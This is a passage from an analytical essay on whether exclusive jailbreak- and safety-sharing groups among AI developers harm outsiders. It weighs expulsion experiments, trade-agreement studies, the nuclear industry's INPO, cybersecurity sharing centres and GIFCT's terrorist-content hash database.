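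Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, put 128 students at Brown University into groups of 16 for games of 15 periods. Each student received 10 experimental dollars a period, and every dollar contributed to the group's pot paid 20 cents to each member. In the expulsion version, members saw what everyone had contributed and could then vote people out. If at least half the group voted against somebody, that person spent the rest of the game in a second group, with 5 dollars a period and no votes.

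In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005), 96 students in Bonn played in groups of six for ten periods with exclusion and ten without. Three votes were enough to exclude a player from a group of five or six. Excluded players kept their 10 tokens a period but took no further part. In a full group where everyone contributed everything, each member would have earned 36 tokens a period.

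*Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma* (Solda and Villeval, 2020) tested temporary exclusion with 208 people in Lyon, who played in groups of four for 20 periods. The pot started full and players decided how much to take out, so what they left counts as their contribution. Depending on the treatment, exclusion by vote lasted one period, three periods, or as long as the group chose.

| Group size | Contributions without exclusion | Contributions with exclusion, among those still in the group |
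|---|---|---|
| 16 | 67% at first, 8% at the end | 83% at first, 98% by period 12 |
| 6 | Fell sharply after the first periods | Above 80% after the first periods |
| 4, excluded for one period | 15% on average | 49% on average |
| 4, excluded for three periods | 15% on average | 75% on average |

These effects are large, and they support the argument that a group can get more out of its members if it can exclude them. At Brown, contributions were higher from the first period, before anyone had been voted out. People who received some votes, but too few to be expelled, also took them as a warning and usually contributed more in the next period.

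The figures are less impressive when they include the people who were excluded. In Bonn, the groups excluded 33 of the 96 students, and average contributions were about 70% if excluded students count as contributing nothing. The journal version, *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2010), still finds that average earnings rose overall. Average earnings also rose at Brown. Groups there expelled 4.5 people on average if they had just played a game without expulsion, 2.25 if they hadn't played before, and 1.25 if they had just played a game with expulsion. In Lyon, the people who stayed in their groups earned more, but average earnings across everyone were about the same as without exclusion.

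Expelled students at Brown soon stopped contributing to their new group, which was too small for contributions to pay off. If 12 people remained in the main group and contributed everything, each earned 24 dollars a period, while each member of a second group where nobody contributed earned 5. The main group often lost contributions too, because most expelled students had put money into the pot in the period when the others voted them out, an average of about 6 dollars out of 10.

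That loss matters more for AI safety than in the game, where the main group's members weren't harmed when expelled students stopped contributing to their own group. Suppose each of 16 developers has a 5% risk of a serious accident if it does no safety work and a 1% risk if it does a lot. If none does any safety work, the risk of at least one serious accident is 56%. If the threat of expulsion makes 12 of them careful but the four expelled developers do nothing, the risk is 28%, and if all 16 are careful, it is 15%. With these invented numbers, a threat that works on most developers is much better than no threat, but the few developers it doesn't persuade account for a lot of the remaining risk.

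### Conditions that AI developers may not meet

Players in these games could see exactly how much everyone had contributed, so the groups at Brown expelled only the lowest contributors, or the next lowest along with them. An AI developer can't see which jailbreaks a partner has found but not shared. A member that shares ten minor findings and hides a major one may look like a generous contributor, and the threat of expulsion gives it little reason to reveal the major one.

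The threat of expulsion must also last if it is to keep members contributing. At Brown, there was no vote after the final period, and contributions collapsed in that period. Cinyabuguma and colleagues call this the "dark side" of expulsion, because members had learned to fear the vote rather than to trust each other. A company that expects to leave a sharing group soon, or to get so far ahead that it no longer needs the others, might also stop contributing because it no longer fears expulsion.

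Everyone in these experiments also started inside the group and could stay by contributing. Their position resembles that of the Frontier Model Forum's members more than that of a developer the Forum would not admit. If a company can't get in no matter how much it contributes, for instance because of its nationality, the threat of exclusion gives it no reason to do more safety work.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports an experiment on a group that people could join by contributing. The 600 students played five to a game, as countries that traded with each other and could also pay for a public good such as a stable climate. Players could vote to link trade to the public good, so that countries that paid would put tariffs on countries that didn't.

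The voting rule mattered most when the benefits of trade were relatively small. When a single vote was enough to create the link, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half got nearly everyone to pay. When the link needed four votes out of five, and everyone who voted for it then had to pay, only eight of the 20 groups adopted it at first. By the last vote, 15 had adopted it, and everyone in those groups paid. In the five groups without the link, players paid 25% of the time. The groups chose whether to adopt the link, so those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. The results suggest that a few AI developers who try to penalise the rest may do worse than a group that first gets most developers to commit.

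Exclusion can also cause resentment that lasts after readmission. In Lyon, returning players generally took less from the pot than before, but many voted against the people who might have excluded them. When the rules fixed exclusion at one period, 43% of returning players voted to exclude everyone else in their group. Only 8% did so when the group had chosen one period but could have chosen three. Solda and Villeval conclude that the group's perceived intentions matter as well as the length of the punishment. If a safety-sharing group turns a developer away and admits it later, the developer may be less willing to cooperate, especially if the refusal seemed harsher than necessary.

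### An experiment on outsiders

All of these experiments involve individuals playing for small sums, whereas an AI company has investors, lawyers and safety staff, and billions of dollars at stake. The race also leaves out harm to others, since a setback hurts only the player who has it. No published experiment appears to let some racers share safety improvements while others go without.

A suitable experiment would put three people in a race and pick two at random to receive a safety improvement. In other groups, all three players or none would receive it. A setback to any player would cost the whole group money, and the experimenters would compare how often the third player chose Unsafe across the groups. They could also run a version in which the improvement makes its recipients faster, to separate the effect of missing out on safety material from the effect of falling behind.

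## Measured effects of trade agreements on countries outside them

Governments publish their tariffs, and customs offices record the type, origin and price of goods that cross the border, so economists can measure how a trade agreement affected countries outside it. Their main studies cover the prices outsiders get, the amounts they sell and the tariffs they face in later years. A few cover agreements on product standards and testing, the closest parallel to safety sharing.

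### Outsiders' prices

In theory, an outsider that wants to keep selling to a trade bloc may have to cut its prices. *How Regional Blocs Affect Excluded Countries* (Chang and Winters, 1999) checked whether this happened in Brazil after 1991, when Brazil, Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay agreed to form the MERCOSUR customs union. The members roughly halved their tariffs on each other's goods at the end of 1991 and removed nearly all of them over the next three years.

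Chang and Winters used trade records covering more than 5,000 products. For each product, they compared the price an outside country's exporters got in Brazil with the price they got elsewhere. This comparison largely removes the effect of changes that affected prices everywhere, such as a rise in oil prices. Between 1991 and 1996, the prices of US, Japanese and Korean goods in Brazil fell by about 15% relative to their prices in other markets.

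Brazil also had runaway inflation and a new currency in those years, so the 15% could have had other causes. But tariffs fell by different amounts for different products, which let Chang and Winters estimate the effect of the tariffs separately. They found that outside exporters cut their prices by around a third of the cut in Argentina's tariff, which averaged 26 percentage points. That would account for a price drop of roughly 9%.

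Exporters lost an estimated $624 million a year in the United States, $236 million in Germany, $59 million in Japan, $17 million in Chile and $14 million in Korea. These figures are crude because they are based on the assumption that the agreement affected all of a country's exports to Brazil, and they leave out changes in the amounts sold. Brazil also lowered many of its tariffs on outsiders during the period, but they gained too little from this to offset their losses. So a bloc can hurt outsiders even while lowering its barriers against them, and Article XXIV allows this.

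An AI developer outside a sharing arrangement could face the same pressure to cut prices. If a bank can buy a chatbot from a member that has fixed more jailbreaks, the outsider may have to offer a discount to keep the bank as a customer. The bank gains whatever the outsider loses, just as Brazilian buyers gained from cheaper American goods. However, the outsider then has less money to spend on safety staff, and the bank's savings don't pay for replacements.

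### Outsiders' sales

Studies of North American trade differ on how much business outsiders lost. Canada and the United States began removing tariffs on each other's goods in 1989, and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) added Mexico in 1994. *Trade creation and trade diversion* (Clausing, 2001) found that the 1989 agreement created a lot of trade and diverted little from outsiders. *The Long and Short of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement* (Trefler, 2004) and *NAFTA's and CUSFTA's Impact on International Trade* (Romalis, 2005) found substantial diversion.

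| Study | Imports examined | What they are compared with | Effect on imports from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clausing | US imports, 1989–1994 | Imports of goods with smaller tariff cuts | Little or none |
| Trefler | Canadian imports, 1980–1996 | The same industry's growth before the agreement | Down by about a third in the industries with the deepest cuts |
| Romalis | North American imports, 1989–1999 | European imports of the same goods | Down by 2.8% to 3.9% for each 1% cut in tariffs between members |

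Romalis has a convincing explanation for Clausing's result. The agreement gave Canada its biggest advantages in simple manufactured goods such as clothing and shoes, because those goods had the highest tariffs. Emerging economies were getting much better at making the same goods, so their sales to the United States would have grown quickly without the agreement. Suppose their shirt sales would have doubled without the agreement but rose only 60% with it, the same as their sales of everything else. Clausing's method would show no diversion, because shirt sales grew as fast as sales of other goods.

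Romalis therefore used the European Union to estimate what would have happened otherwise. If the same countries doubled their shirt sales to Europe, the smaller increase in North America suggests that they lost business there. Mexico's own exports show why the comparison is useful. After 1993, Mexico's share of US imports more than tripled in goods where its tariff advantage grew by at least 10 percentage points, but rose by only 23% in goods where the advantage did not grow. In Europe, where Mexico had no trade agreement until 2000, its share of imports of the first group of goods fell by 77%, so American buyers were evidently responding to the tariffs.

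Romalis still finds trade diversion when the comparison covers every country outside NAFTA, including those whose trade relations with Europe or the United States changed during the period, but the estimate falls to between 1.3% and 2.2%.

Clausing and Trefler also studied different sides of the border. In 1988, Canada's average tariff on American manufactured goods was 8.1%, while the US tariff on Canadian goods was 4%, so Canada gave its partner a larger advantage over outsiders. Trefler criticizes all earlier studies of the agreement, including his own, for using yearly figures without allowing for how much each year's figure tends to resemble the last. This makes their estimates look more precise than they are. On balance, Trefler and Romalis have the better evidence, and outsiders probably did lose sales.

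Trefler nevertheless concludes that the agreement made the average Canadian better off, using a formula that weighs trade creation against diversion. In the industries with the deepest cuts, imports from the United States rose by 0.54 on a logarithmic scale (about 72%) and imports from other countries fell by 0.40 (about 33%). The United States supplied 80% of Canada's imports, so the formula gives

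$$0.8\times0.54-0.2\times0.40=0.35$$

A positive number means that Canada gained. Outsiders could lose a third of their sales in these industries without changing the result much, because they supplied only a fifth of the imports and the formula measures Canadians' welfare. A similar calculation for AI safety would be misleading if it weighted developers by market share, because a developer with 5% of the market could still cause a serious accident, and its full chance of doing so adds to the overall risk.

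An average across outsiders can also hide large differences between them. Romalis estimates that the agreements barely changed total trade between the rest of the world and either Canada or the United States, because outsiders sold less in heavily protected industries and more in some others. The estimated effect on the rest of the world's income was small, but a shirt exporter may still have suffered badly. Similarly, if a sharing arrangement has little effect on most outside developers but pushes one close competitor to skip tests, the average effect will be small but overall risk may still rise.

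### Whether members later lowered barriers to outsiders

Studies also conflict on whether trade blocs lead to wider free trade or obstruct it, which Bown and Tovar (2016) describe as a puzzle. In *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, Limão (2006) found that in the worldwide talks that ended in 1994, the United States cut tariffs less on goods that it was already importing under preferential agreements. Karacaovali and Limão (2008) found the same pattern in the European Union.

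*Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?* (Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas, 2008) found the opposite in Latin America. The study followed tariffs in ten countries and 100 industries from 1990 to 2001. When a country in a free trade area removed a 15% tariff for a partner, it later tended to cut its tariff on outsiders by more than three percentage points. The cut was larger where the partner had been an important supplier. In customs unions, the study found no clear change in tariffs on outsiders.

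A government might cut both tariffs on a good because that good is easier to open to competition, without one cut causing the other. Estevadeordal and colleagues argue that this would produce the same pattern in customs unions, where it does not appear. They also predicted each country's tariff cuts from its partners' cuts, since Latin American countries usually exchange preferences, and still found the effect. The comparison between the two kinds of agreement is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would be, because countries choose which kind to join.

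Both sets of findings can be true, because the countries gave preferences in different circumstances. Latin American tariffs were high, so buying from a partner instead of a cheaper outsider could waste a lot of money, and a government could reduce that waste by lowering its tariff on the outsider. American and European tariffs were already low, which made the waste smaller. The Latin American governments could also cut tariffs on their own, whereas Limão's studies concern cuts that governments negotiated in worldwide talks.

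The preferences also served different purposes. Latin American countries mostly exchanged them for access to each other's markets, while the United States and the European Union often gave them to poorer countries in return for something else, such as help against drug trafficking. *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block* (Limão, 2007) models how this discourages wider tariff cuts. If the United States dropped its tariff on flowers for everyone, a country that had earned tariff-free access by cooperating on drugs would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

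Both findings suggest ways to design a sharing arrangement. Suppose a group gives a small developer its jailbreak reports in return for a promise not to train on members' outputs. Publishing the reports would remove the reward for keeping the promise, so the group would have a reason to keep them private even after the danger had passed. A group whose members exchange reports only for other reports doesn't have this reason for secrecy.

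The contrast between free trade areas and customs unions also fits the theory that a group is more likely to open up if its members don't need each other's permission. Commitments made outside the group may also help. In a summary for VoxEU, Estevadeordal and colleagues report that free trade areas led to deeper tariff cuts where a country's WTO commitments already prevented it from raising them. A developer that had publicly promised never to publish less than it does now might similarly be more likely to publish more.

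### Standards, tests and rules of origin

Safety standards, like tariffs, can make it harder to sell goods abroad. An exported kettle, for example, usually has to meet the importing country's standard, and a laboratory trusted by that country has to confirm that it does. Countries can reduce this obstacle through harmonisation, in which they adopt a single standard, or through mutual recognition of tests, in which each keeps its own standard but accepts certificates from the other's laboratories.

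Harmonising standards can help or hurt outsiders. Suppose a maker in country C pays 50,000 to certify a kettle under country A's strict standard and 20,000 under country B's looser one. If A and B both adopt the strict standard, a maker that sells in both countries pays 50,000 instead of 70,000. A maker that sells only in B now pays 50,000 instead of 20,000. It also gains the right to sell in A, but that is worth little if it makes cheap kettles that A's customers don't want.

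Mutual recognition of tests seems safer for outsiders because no standard changes, but its effect on them depends largely on the rule of origin, which sets where a product must come from to benefit from the agreement. Suppose that countries A and B each required kettles to be tested in their own laboratories, and that the two tests together cost 40,000. After the agreement, one laboratory can test a kettle against both standards for 25,000. The table shows what a maker pays to sell in both countries.

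| Arrangement | Maker in A or B | Maker in C |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Recognition of tests for all kettles | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Recognition of tests only for kettles made in A or B | 25,000 | 40,000 |

In the last row, C's maker pays as much as before but its competitors pay 15,000 less, even though its kettle could be identical to theirs and pass the same test in the same laboratory.

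Rules of origin make more sense for tariffs than for safety tests. In a free trade area, C could avoid A's high tariff by shipping steel to B, where the tariff is low, and then sending it on to A. A rule of origin prevents this by requiring that the steel be made in B. Rules of origin are unnecessary for safety tests, because a kettle that has passed is safe enough to sell wherever it was made.

Chen and Mattoo (2008), in *Regionalism in Standards*, used data on which agreements applied to which industries to measure the effects of harmonisation and mutual recognition. Both increased trade between members, but not necessarily trade with other countries. Harmonisation could reduce outsiders' exports, especially to markets where the new standard was stricter than the old one. Mutual recognition promoted trade more consistently, except where it came with a restrictive rule of origin. In those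 cases, members traded more with each other and bought less from other countries.

The result for harmonisation is hard to interpret as harm. A stricter standard that keeps out dangerous kettles is working, but the trade figures would show the same fall in exports if it kept out safe ones. The result for rules of origin is more worrying because these rules exclude products based on where they were made, even if they are safe.

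A group of AI developers could write either kind of rule. Suppose its members agree on a jailbreak test and approve several evaluators to run it, and banks start asking for the results. If any developer may submit a model, an outsider gets a ready-made test that its customers trust. If the evaluators may test only members' models, the outsider has to pay for a different test that the banks may not accept, even if its chatbot resists just as many jailbreaks. The public also loses a chance to compare the outsider's chatbot with the members'. The group could keep its test questions confidential without excluding outsiders by having the evaluator run the test and give each outsider only its score.

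Rules of origin can also affect companies further up the supply chain. Under NAFTA, Mexican goods had to contain enough North American material to qualify for the agreement's lower US tariffs. Romalis suggests that this led Mexican factories to buy more American and Canadian components, regardless of Mexico's own tariffs. In AI, a group might certify an app only if it runs on a member's model. The app's maker would then have a reason to drop an outsider's model, and the outsider would lose business even though the maker never dealt with the group's safety material.

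Some outsiders can get around such rules by setting up operations inside the group's territory. Brazil raised its tariff on imported cars to 70% in 1995 but charged 35% to foreign companies that also built cars locally. Chang and Winters note that the policy hurt Japanese and Korean companies, which had no plants there, and that rules of this kind led several multinationals to build factories inside MERCOSUR. An AI developer could open an office in another country fairly easily, but that would not help if a group excluded it because of its ownership or because members saw it as a dangerous competitor.

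*Trade Creation and Trade Diversion in Deep Agreements* (Mattoo, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2017) found that agreements covering many areas besides tariffs, such as competition policy and investment, create more trade and divert less from outsiders than narrow agreements do. Some of their provisions increase trade with outsiders. This supports Baldwin's argument that governments find it hard to apply regulations only to their partners' companies. For example, a law that makes a country's courts or customs offices work better helps every foreign seller. But the study measures how many areas an agreement covers, so an agreement that helps outsiders overall could still contain a restrictive testing rule that harms them.

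### Measuring exclusion among AI developers

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI. The one-third fall in Canada's imports from outsiders can't be used to estimate how many warnings an outside developer will miss, because there is no way to convert a jailbreak report into an equivalent tariff cut. Trade figures also can't show whether an outsider that loses customers will cut corners on safety.

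Methods from the trade studies could help measure the effects of exclusive safety sharing. A simple before-and-after comparison could miss the harm from exclusion, because an outsider's chatbot may be getting safer every year as developers across the field learn, much as emerging economies were selling more shirts every year. A researcher could instead compare how long flaws go unfixed in an outsider's chatbot when members share them privately and when somebody publishes them.

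Suppose that before a sharing agreement, outsiders took 14 days to fix published flaws and 25 days to fix flaws that a member had found first. After the agreement, they take 10 and 36 days, respectively. Outsiders have become faster at repairs in general but slower to fix flaws that members find, perhaps because members now send those findings to each other instead of publishing them. If outsiders' repair time for member-found flaws had instead fallen to 21 days, the agreement would probably have done them no harm, even if members were now fixing the same flaws in three days.

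The researcher would need the members' private records to know which flaws they had shared and when. Even then, the records would show only for how many days somebody could have misused the outsider's chatbot. To calculate the change in overall risk, the researcher would also have to estimate how often attackers find and use a flaw in that time.

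## Safety-sharing groups in nuclear power, cybersecurity and online platforms

Companies in some other industries have shared safety information in closed groups for decades, and their experience is more direct evidence about exclusion than trade statistics are. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) suggests that AI developers learn from nuclear energy. But the American nuclear industry's group has had almost no outsiders, so most of the evidence about outsiders comes from cybersecurity and social media.

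### Nuclear operators

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company responsible for building or running a commercial US nuclear plant has been a member since then, and there were 27 members in 2007. The companies joined because they recognised that what one of them did would affect all the others.

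INPO's own staff and engineers on loan from other companies regularly inspect each plant, using standards that are often stricter than the law requires. INPO shares the results only with the company that runs the plant. Members also report equipment failures and other events, and INPO passes the lessons on to all members. In return, members agree not to use what they learn for commercial advantage.

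INPO has no legal power over its members. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the company's chief executive, then with its board, and can finally suspend the company from membership. A suspended company would have trouble getting insurance, partly because the industry's joint insurer reads INPO's inspection reports. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. That could mean the threat works, or that INPO is reluctant to carry it out.

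In the early 1980s, a typical US nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91% and most plants had none of these shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the country has not had a nuclear accident since INPO's founding.

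It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every American operator belongs, so there are no non-member plants in the country to compare. All the plants must also follow the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO vice president gave the companies' own staff most of the credit and also mentioned several other industry bodies. Camacho describes a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But any such model depends on an assumption about how the plants would have performed without INPO.

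The companies also had a commercial reason to improve. Place told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. At that price, a plant that went from six shutdowns a year to none would save about $60 million annually. AI developers can't count on such a direct return from fixing jailbreaks, so they may need more outside pressure to keep fixing them.

### What INPO's private warnings did to public ones

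The NRC also warns the industry about safety problems, and it publishes its warnings. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that the NRC had issued about 90 public notices in each of the previous two years, but had dropped about 12 others because INPO had already warned its members privately.

One of these concerned a type of relief valve that several plants had adjusted wrongly, which could have made a reactor harder to shut down safely. NRC staff were drafting a notice in February 1990 when INPO sent out its own report, and the staff decided a second warning would be redundant. INPO's reports are confidential, so the public did not learn that the regulator thought the problem might be widespread, although much of the factual information was available in reports the plants had filed.

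No American operator missed a warning, because all of them belonged to INPO. An operator outside INPO would have missed about 12 notices in two years, even though neither INPO nor the NRC meant to withhold anything from it. A rule modelled on Article XXIV would not cover this danger, because nobody tightened a publication policy. A government agency that knows the leading AI developers have already exchanged a warning might likewise see no need to publish it. The auditors recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out, and AI regulators could adopt the same practice.

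Private inspections could displace public ones too. In 1982, the NRC began making fewer special inspections of plant management because INPO was doing similar ones. The auditors found no evidence that by 1991 the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections.

### Nuclear companies outside the group

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators created the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which does similar work through regional centres. INPO lends staff to some of the other centres. Place told Gallier that it does so largely because a badly run plant anywhere could affect the plants INPO is responsible for. Several companies left the association's Moscow centre because of the war in Ukraine, but they moved to its Paris centre, so they could leave without losing access to safety information.

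Dozens of American firms, many of them started by technology entrepreneurs, now want to build new kinds of reactor, and some may not join INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, thought it too early to commit to a system designed around large conventional reactors. Some newcomers also worry about protecting their designs, so INPO is offering them confidentiality agreements. It has also set up a committee through which they can suggest changes to how INPO works.

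At least one newcomer has gone further and joined INPO as an operating member. TerraPower (2026) announced in July that it was the first advanced reactor company to do so. It joined before applying for its operating licence, which it plans to do by March 2028, according to ANS's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

These outsiders differ from an AI developer that a group has turned away, because INPO wants them to join. Most of them have never built a reactor, so nobody can yet compare their safety with the members'. Insurers may push them to join before there are any results to compare, since insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. If AI developers had to insure against serious accidents, insurers could put similar pressure on them, but that would be fair only to developers that the group was willing to admit.

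INPO's success has attracted imitators. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Claims Journal (2010) reported that a presidential commission was considering a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman wanted this in addition to strong federal regulation. That seems sensible, because INPO has always worked alongside a regulator that can punish the companies it inspects.

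### When sharing replaces a firm's own security work

A 1998 presidential directive encouraged American industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, in which companies warn each other about cyberattacks and share ways to stop them. In January 2001, 19 technology companies announced one for their industry. Members are often competitors, and joining is voluntary.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, ask whether such sharing makes firms more secure or just saves them money. In their model, two firms each choose how much to spend on security. Firm $i$ picks its spending, $x_i$, to make its total expected cost as low as possible:

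$$P_i(x_i,\ \theta_j x_j)\,L_i + x_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the firm's chance of a security breach and $L_i$ is what a breach would cost it. The firm's partner shares a fraction $\theta_j$ of its own security work.

In the simplest version, a partner's work is a perfect substitute for the firm's own. Suppose two firms would each spend 10 without sharing, and each now shares half of its work. Each cuts its spending to 6.67 and receives work worth 3.33 from its partner, for a total of 10. Both firms are as secure as before, and each spends a third less.

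Other assumptions give different results. The middle row of the table applies one of the paper's formulas to invented numbers, and the last row is the paper's own example. A breach costs the firm 100 in both rows.

| Effect of the partner's work | Spending without sharing | Spending with sharing | Breach risk without sharing | Breach risk with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the firm's own work | 10 | 6.67 | No change | No change |
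| Cuts the remaining risk by three-quarters | 9 | 4 | 10% | 5% |
| Cuts the remaining risk by half | 1.70 | 1.56 | 0.185% | 0.194% |

In the last row, the firm spends only slightly less, but this more than doubles its risk. Its partner's help then halves that risk, which leaves it higher than before. The firm still gains because it saves 0.14 and adds less than 0.01 to its expected losses. But if a breach also cost other people 10,000, the extra risk would add about 0.8 to their expected losses, which is more than the firm saved. In general, sharing makes a firm safer only if, at the level of spending that would keep its risk unchanged, another dollar would reduce risk by more than the last dollar did before sharing.

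Among AI developers, shared jailbreak reports seem especially likely to replace a firm's own testing, since a developer that receives 50 reports a month from its partners may decide it can employ fewer people to look for jailbreaks.

Gordon and colleagues find that sharing always lowers the members' combined costs, but they explicitly leave out its effects on firms outside the group. Suppose the simplest version of their model included an outsider that also wants 10 units of security work and picks up a tenth of whatever each member does, perhaps because the members publish some of it. Before the agreement, the outsider gets 2 units this way and does the other 8 itself. Afterwards, the members do less, so it gets 1.33 units and has to do 8.67 itself to stay as secure. An outsider that couldn't afford the extra work would become less safe, even though the members still published the same fraction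 of their work.

The model also predicts that if each firm can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. The more a firm shares, the less its partner needs to spend, and the less the partner then has to share in return. A 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite provides some support for this prediction. About 48% of respondents said that their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% reported incidents to a sharing centre. However, the survey is more than two decades old, and companies may have stayed silent for reasons other than free-riding, such as embarrassment.

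As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the group charge each member for its partner's losses and pay the member a fixed subsidy in return. Each member would then care as much about its partner's breaches as about its own. A group of AI developers could in principle also charge members for outsiders' accidents, which would give them a reason to warn outsiders. The group would have to measure the losses, which would be difficult for anything larger than an ordinary cyberattack.

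### When sharing leads firms to spend more

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by adding customers to the model. Two competing firms decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set prices. Customers buy more from a firm if they trust its security, and they trust it more if the firm's competitor shares useful information with it.

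If this effect on demand is large enough, sharing and spending reinforce each other. When one firm shares more, its competitor shares and invests more too. This response is stronger when the firms' products are more alike, because close competitors are keener to avoid a price war, and better security lets both charge more. Customers get safer products but pay more for them.

The result weakens if the cost of security rises with sales, for example because a firm pays an outside security company a fee based on the firm's size. Sharing then lowers a competitor's cost of serving each customer, which lets the competitor cut prices. If the saving is large, a firm may share less when its competitor shares more, which is closer to the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues describe. If sharing put customers off, neither firm would share.

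Whether AI developers would keep spending on safety therefore depends partly on their customers. If a bank asks for evidence that a chatbot resists jailbreaks, the developer has a reason to continue its own safety research and add its partners' findings to it. A developer has a reason to cut that spending when customers can't tell a safe chatbot from an unsafe one.

Both firms in this model are members, but an outsider would lose customers to them without gaining the trust that each gets from the other's sharing.

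Outsiders can also suffer when a group's secrets leak. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a case in which a hacker intercepted documents from CERT, a US centre that collects reports of security flaws, and posted the details of a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product to a public mailing list. If a group of AI developers had a similar leak, its members would probably have fixed the flaw already, but an outsider would learn about it at the same time as the attackers. A group that keeps unpublished jailbreaks therefore exposes outsiders to a risk they didn't agree to and may not know about.

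### Small firms

Gal-Or and Ghose find that the benefits of sharing grow with firm size, because each improvement in security applies to more sales. A small firm therefore has less reason to join, even if membership is open.

Some small organisations would also struggle to meet the conditions. REN-ISAC, a sharing centre for universities and research institutions, requires each member to appoint a manager responsible for information security and a security specialist to take part in the exchange. The centre says its work depends on trust among members, so it has good reason to check who receives its warnings. But a small college may not employ a security specialist, and might then have nobody to act on the warnings even if the centre dropped the requirement.

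These facts show that small organisations face obstacles, but not how much harm results. Gordon and colleagues complained that the data on sharing centres were mostly anecdotal, and Gal-Or and Ghose also asked for rigorous studies. A useful study would count how often firms outside a centre are hit by attacks that its members had already warned each other about. In AI, the likely equivalent is a small developer that receives a jailbreak report but has no staff free to retrain its model. A finished filter that it could install would help it more than the report.

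### Terrorist content and smaller platforms

In June 2017, Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). It runs a shared database of hashes, which are strings of numbers computed from a video, image or document. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash and a label describing the content. Other members check their own platforms for matches. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others also match cropped or edited versions. Nobody can reconstruct the video from its hash, so members can share hashes without spreading the propaganda. Each member decides what to do about a match.

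GIFCT's database accepts only some kinds of material. It began with images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019, GIFCT added recordings that attackers make of their own violence, and it later added attackers' manifestos and links to pages hosting such content.

According to GIFCT's *FAQs*, only member technology companies can use the database, and even governments have no access. The founders paid for the organisation at first, and other members began contributing in 2021. Applicants don't have to meet all the membership criteria when they apply, because GIFCT offers mentoring to help them do so. These entry rules are more generous than the Frontier Model Forum's. Stabile (2025) counted nearly three dozen members, including Amazon, Discord and Dropbox, in *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*.

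That leaves out many platforms. *Terrorist Use of the Internet* describes a study in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism spent seven days following links shared on one messaging app to Islamic State material. It found more than 800 different links to over 90 platforms. The material had spread widely, but a single week of data can't show whether it had moved there from somewhere else.

### Did the content move?

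The broadest evidence comes from *Safe Havens for Hate*, a 2025 book by the political scientist Tamar Mitts, who tracked 114 militant and hate groups across 67 platforms. In *Whack-a-Mole No More*, a review of the book, Olaizola Rosenblat (2025) explains that these groups look for a platform lenient enough to tolerate their content and large enough to give them an audience, rather than simply going wherever the rules are weakest.

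Mitts told Wang (2025), in *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem*, that extremist groups also divide their activity, organising on small, lenient platforms while still using Facebook, X or YouTube to spread milder material. A study by GNET (2019), a research network that GIFCT funds, likewise found that jihadist content was still widely accessible on mainstream social media, despite claims to the contrary. Supporters used the messaging app Telegram to coordinate campaigns on other platforms. Strict rules on large platforms therefore displaced only some of the activity.

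Users who move to another platform may also behave worse after moving. Stabile reports Mitts's finding that people who joined the less regulated platform Gab after Twitter suspended them were significantly more likely to post hateful content after their suspension and to engage with posts from a militia group. Self-selection could explain part of this, since people who join Gab after a suspension are probably angrier than those who give up social media. But the finding suggests that counting displaced users can understate the harm to the platform that receives them.

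Mitts measures strictness by counting the kinds of content that a platform's written rules prohibit, but a platform that prohibits many kinds may not enforce its rules. Olaizola Rosenblat also points out that the book omits WhatsApp and gaming platforms, and that X under Elon Musk combines a huge audience with fairly weak moderation.

These studies compare strict platforms with lenient ones, not GIFCT members with outsiders, which is a bigger problem for the question of exclusion. Large platforms might have driven extremists away by enforcing their own rules, without any shared database. Governments also impose heavier duties on large platforms, which would have the same effect. To isolate the effect of sharing, a researcher could record how often people upload a particular video to outside platforms before and after its hash enters the database, and do the same over that period for similar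 videos that members haven't added yet. If uploads jumped only for the first video, sharing would be the likely cause.

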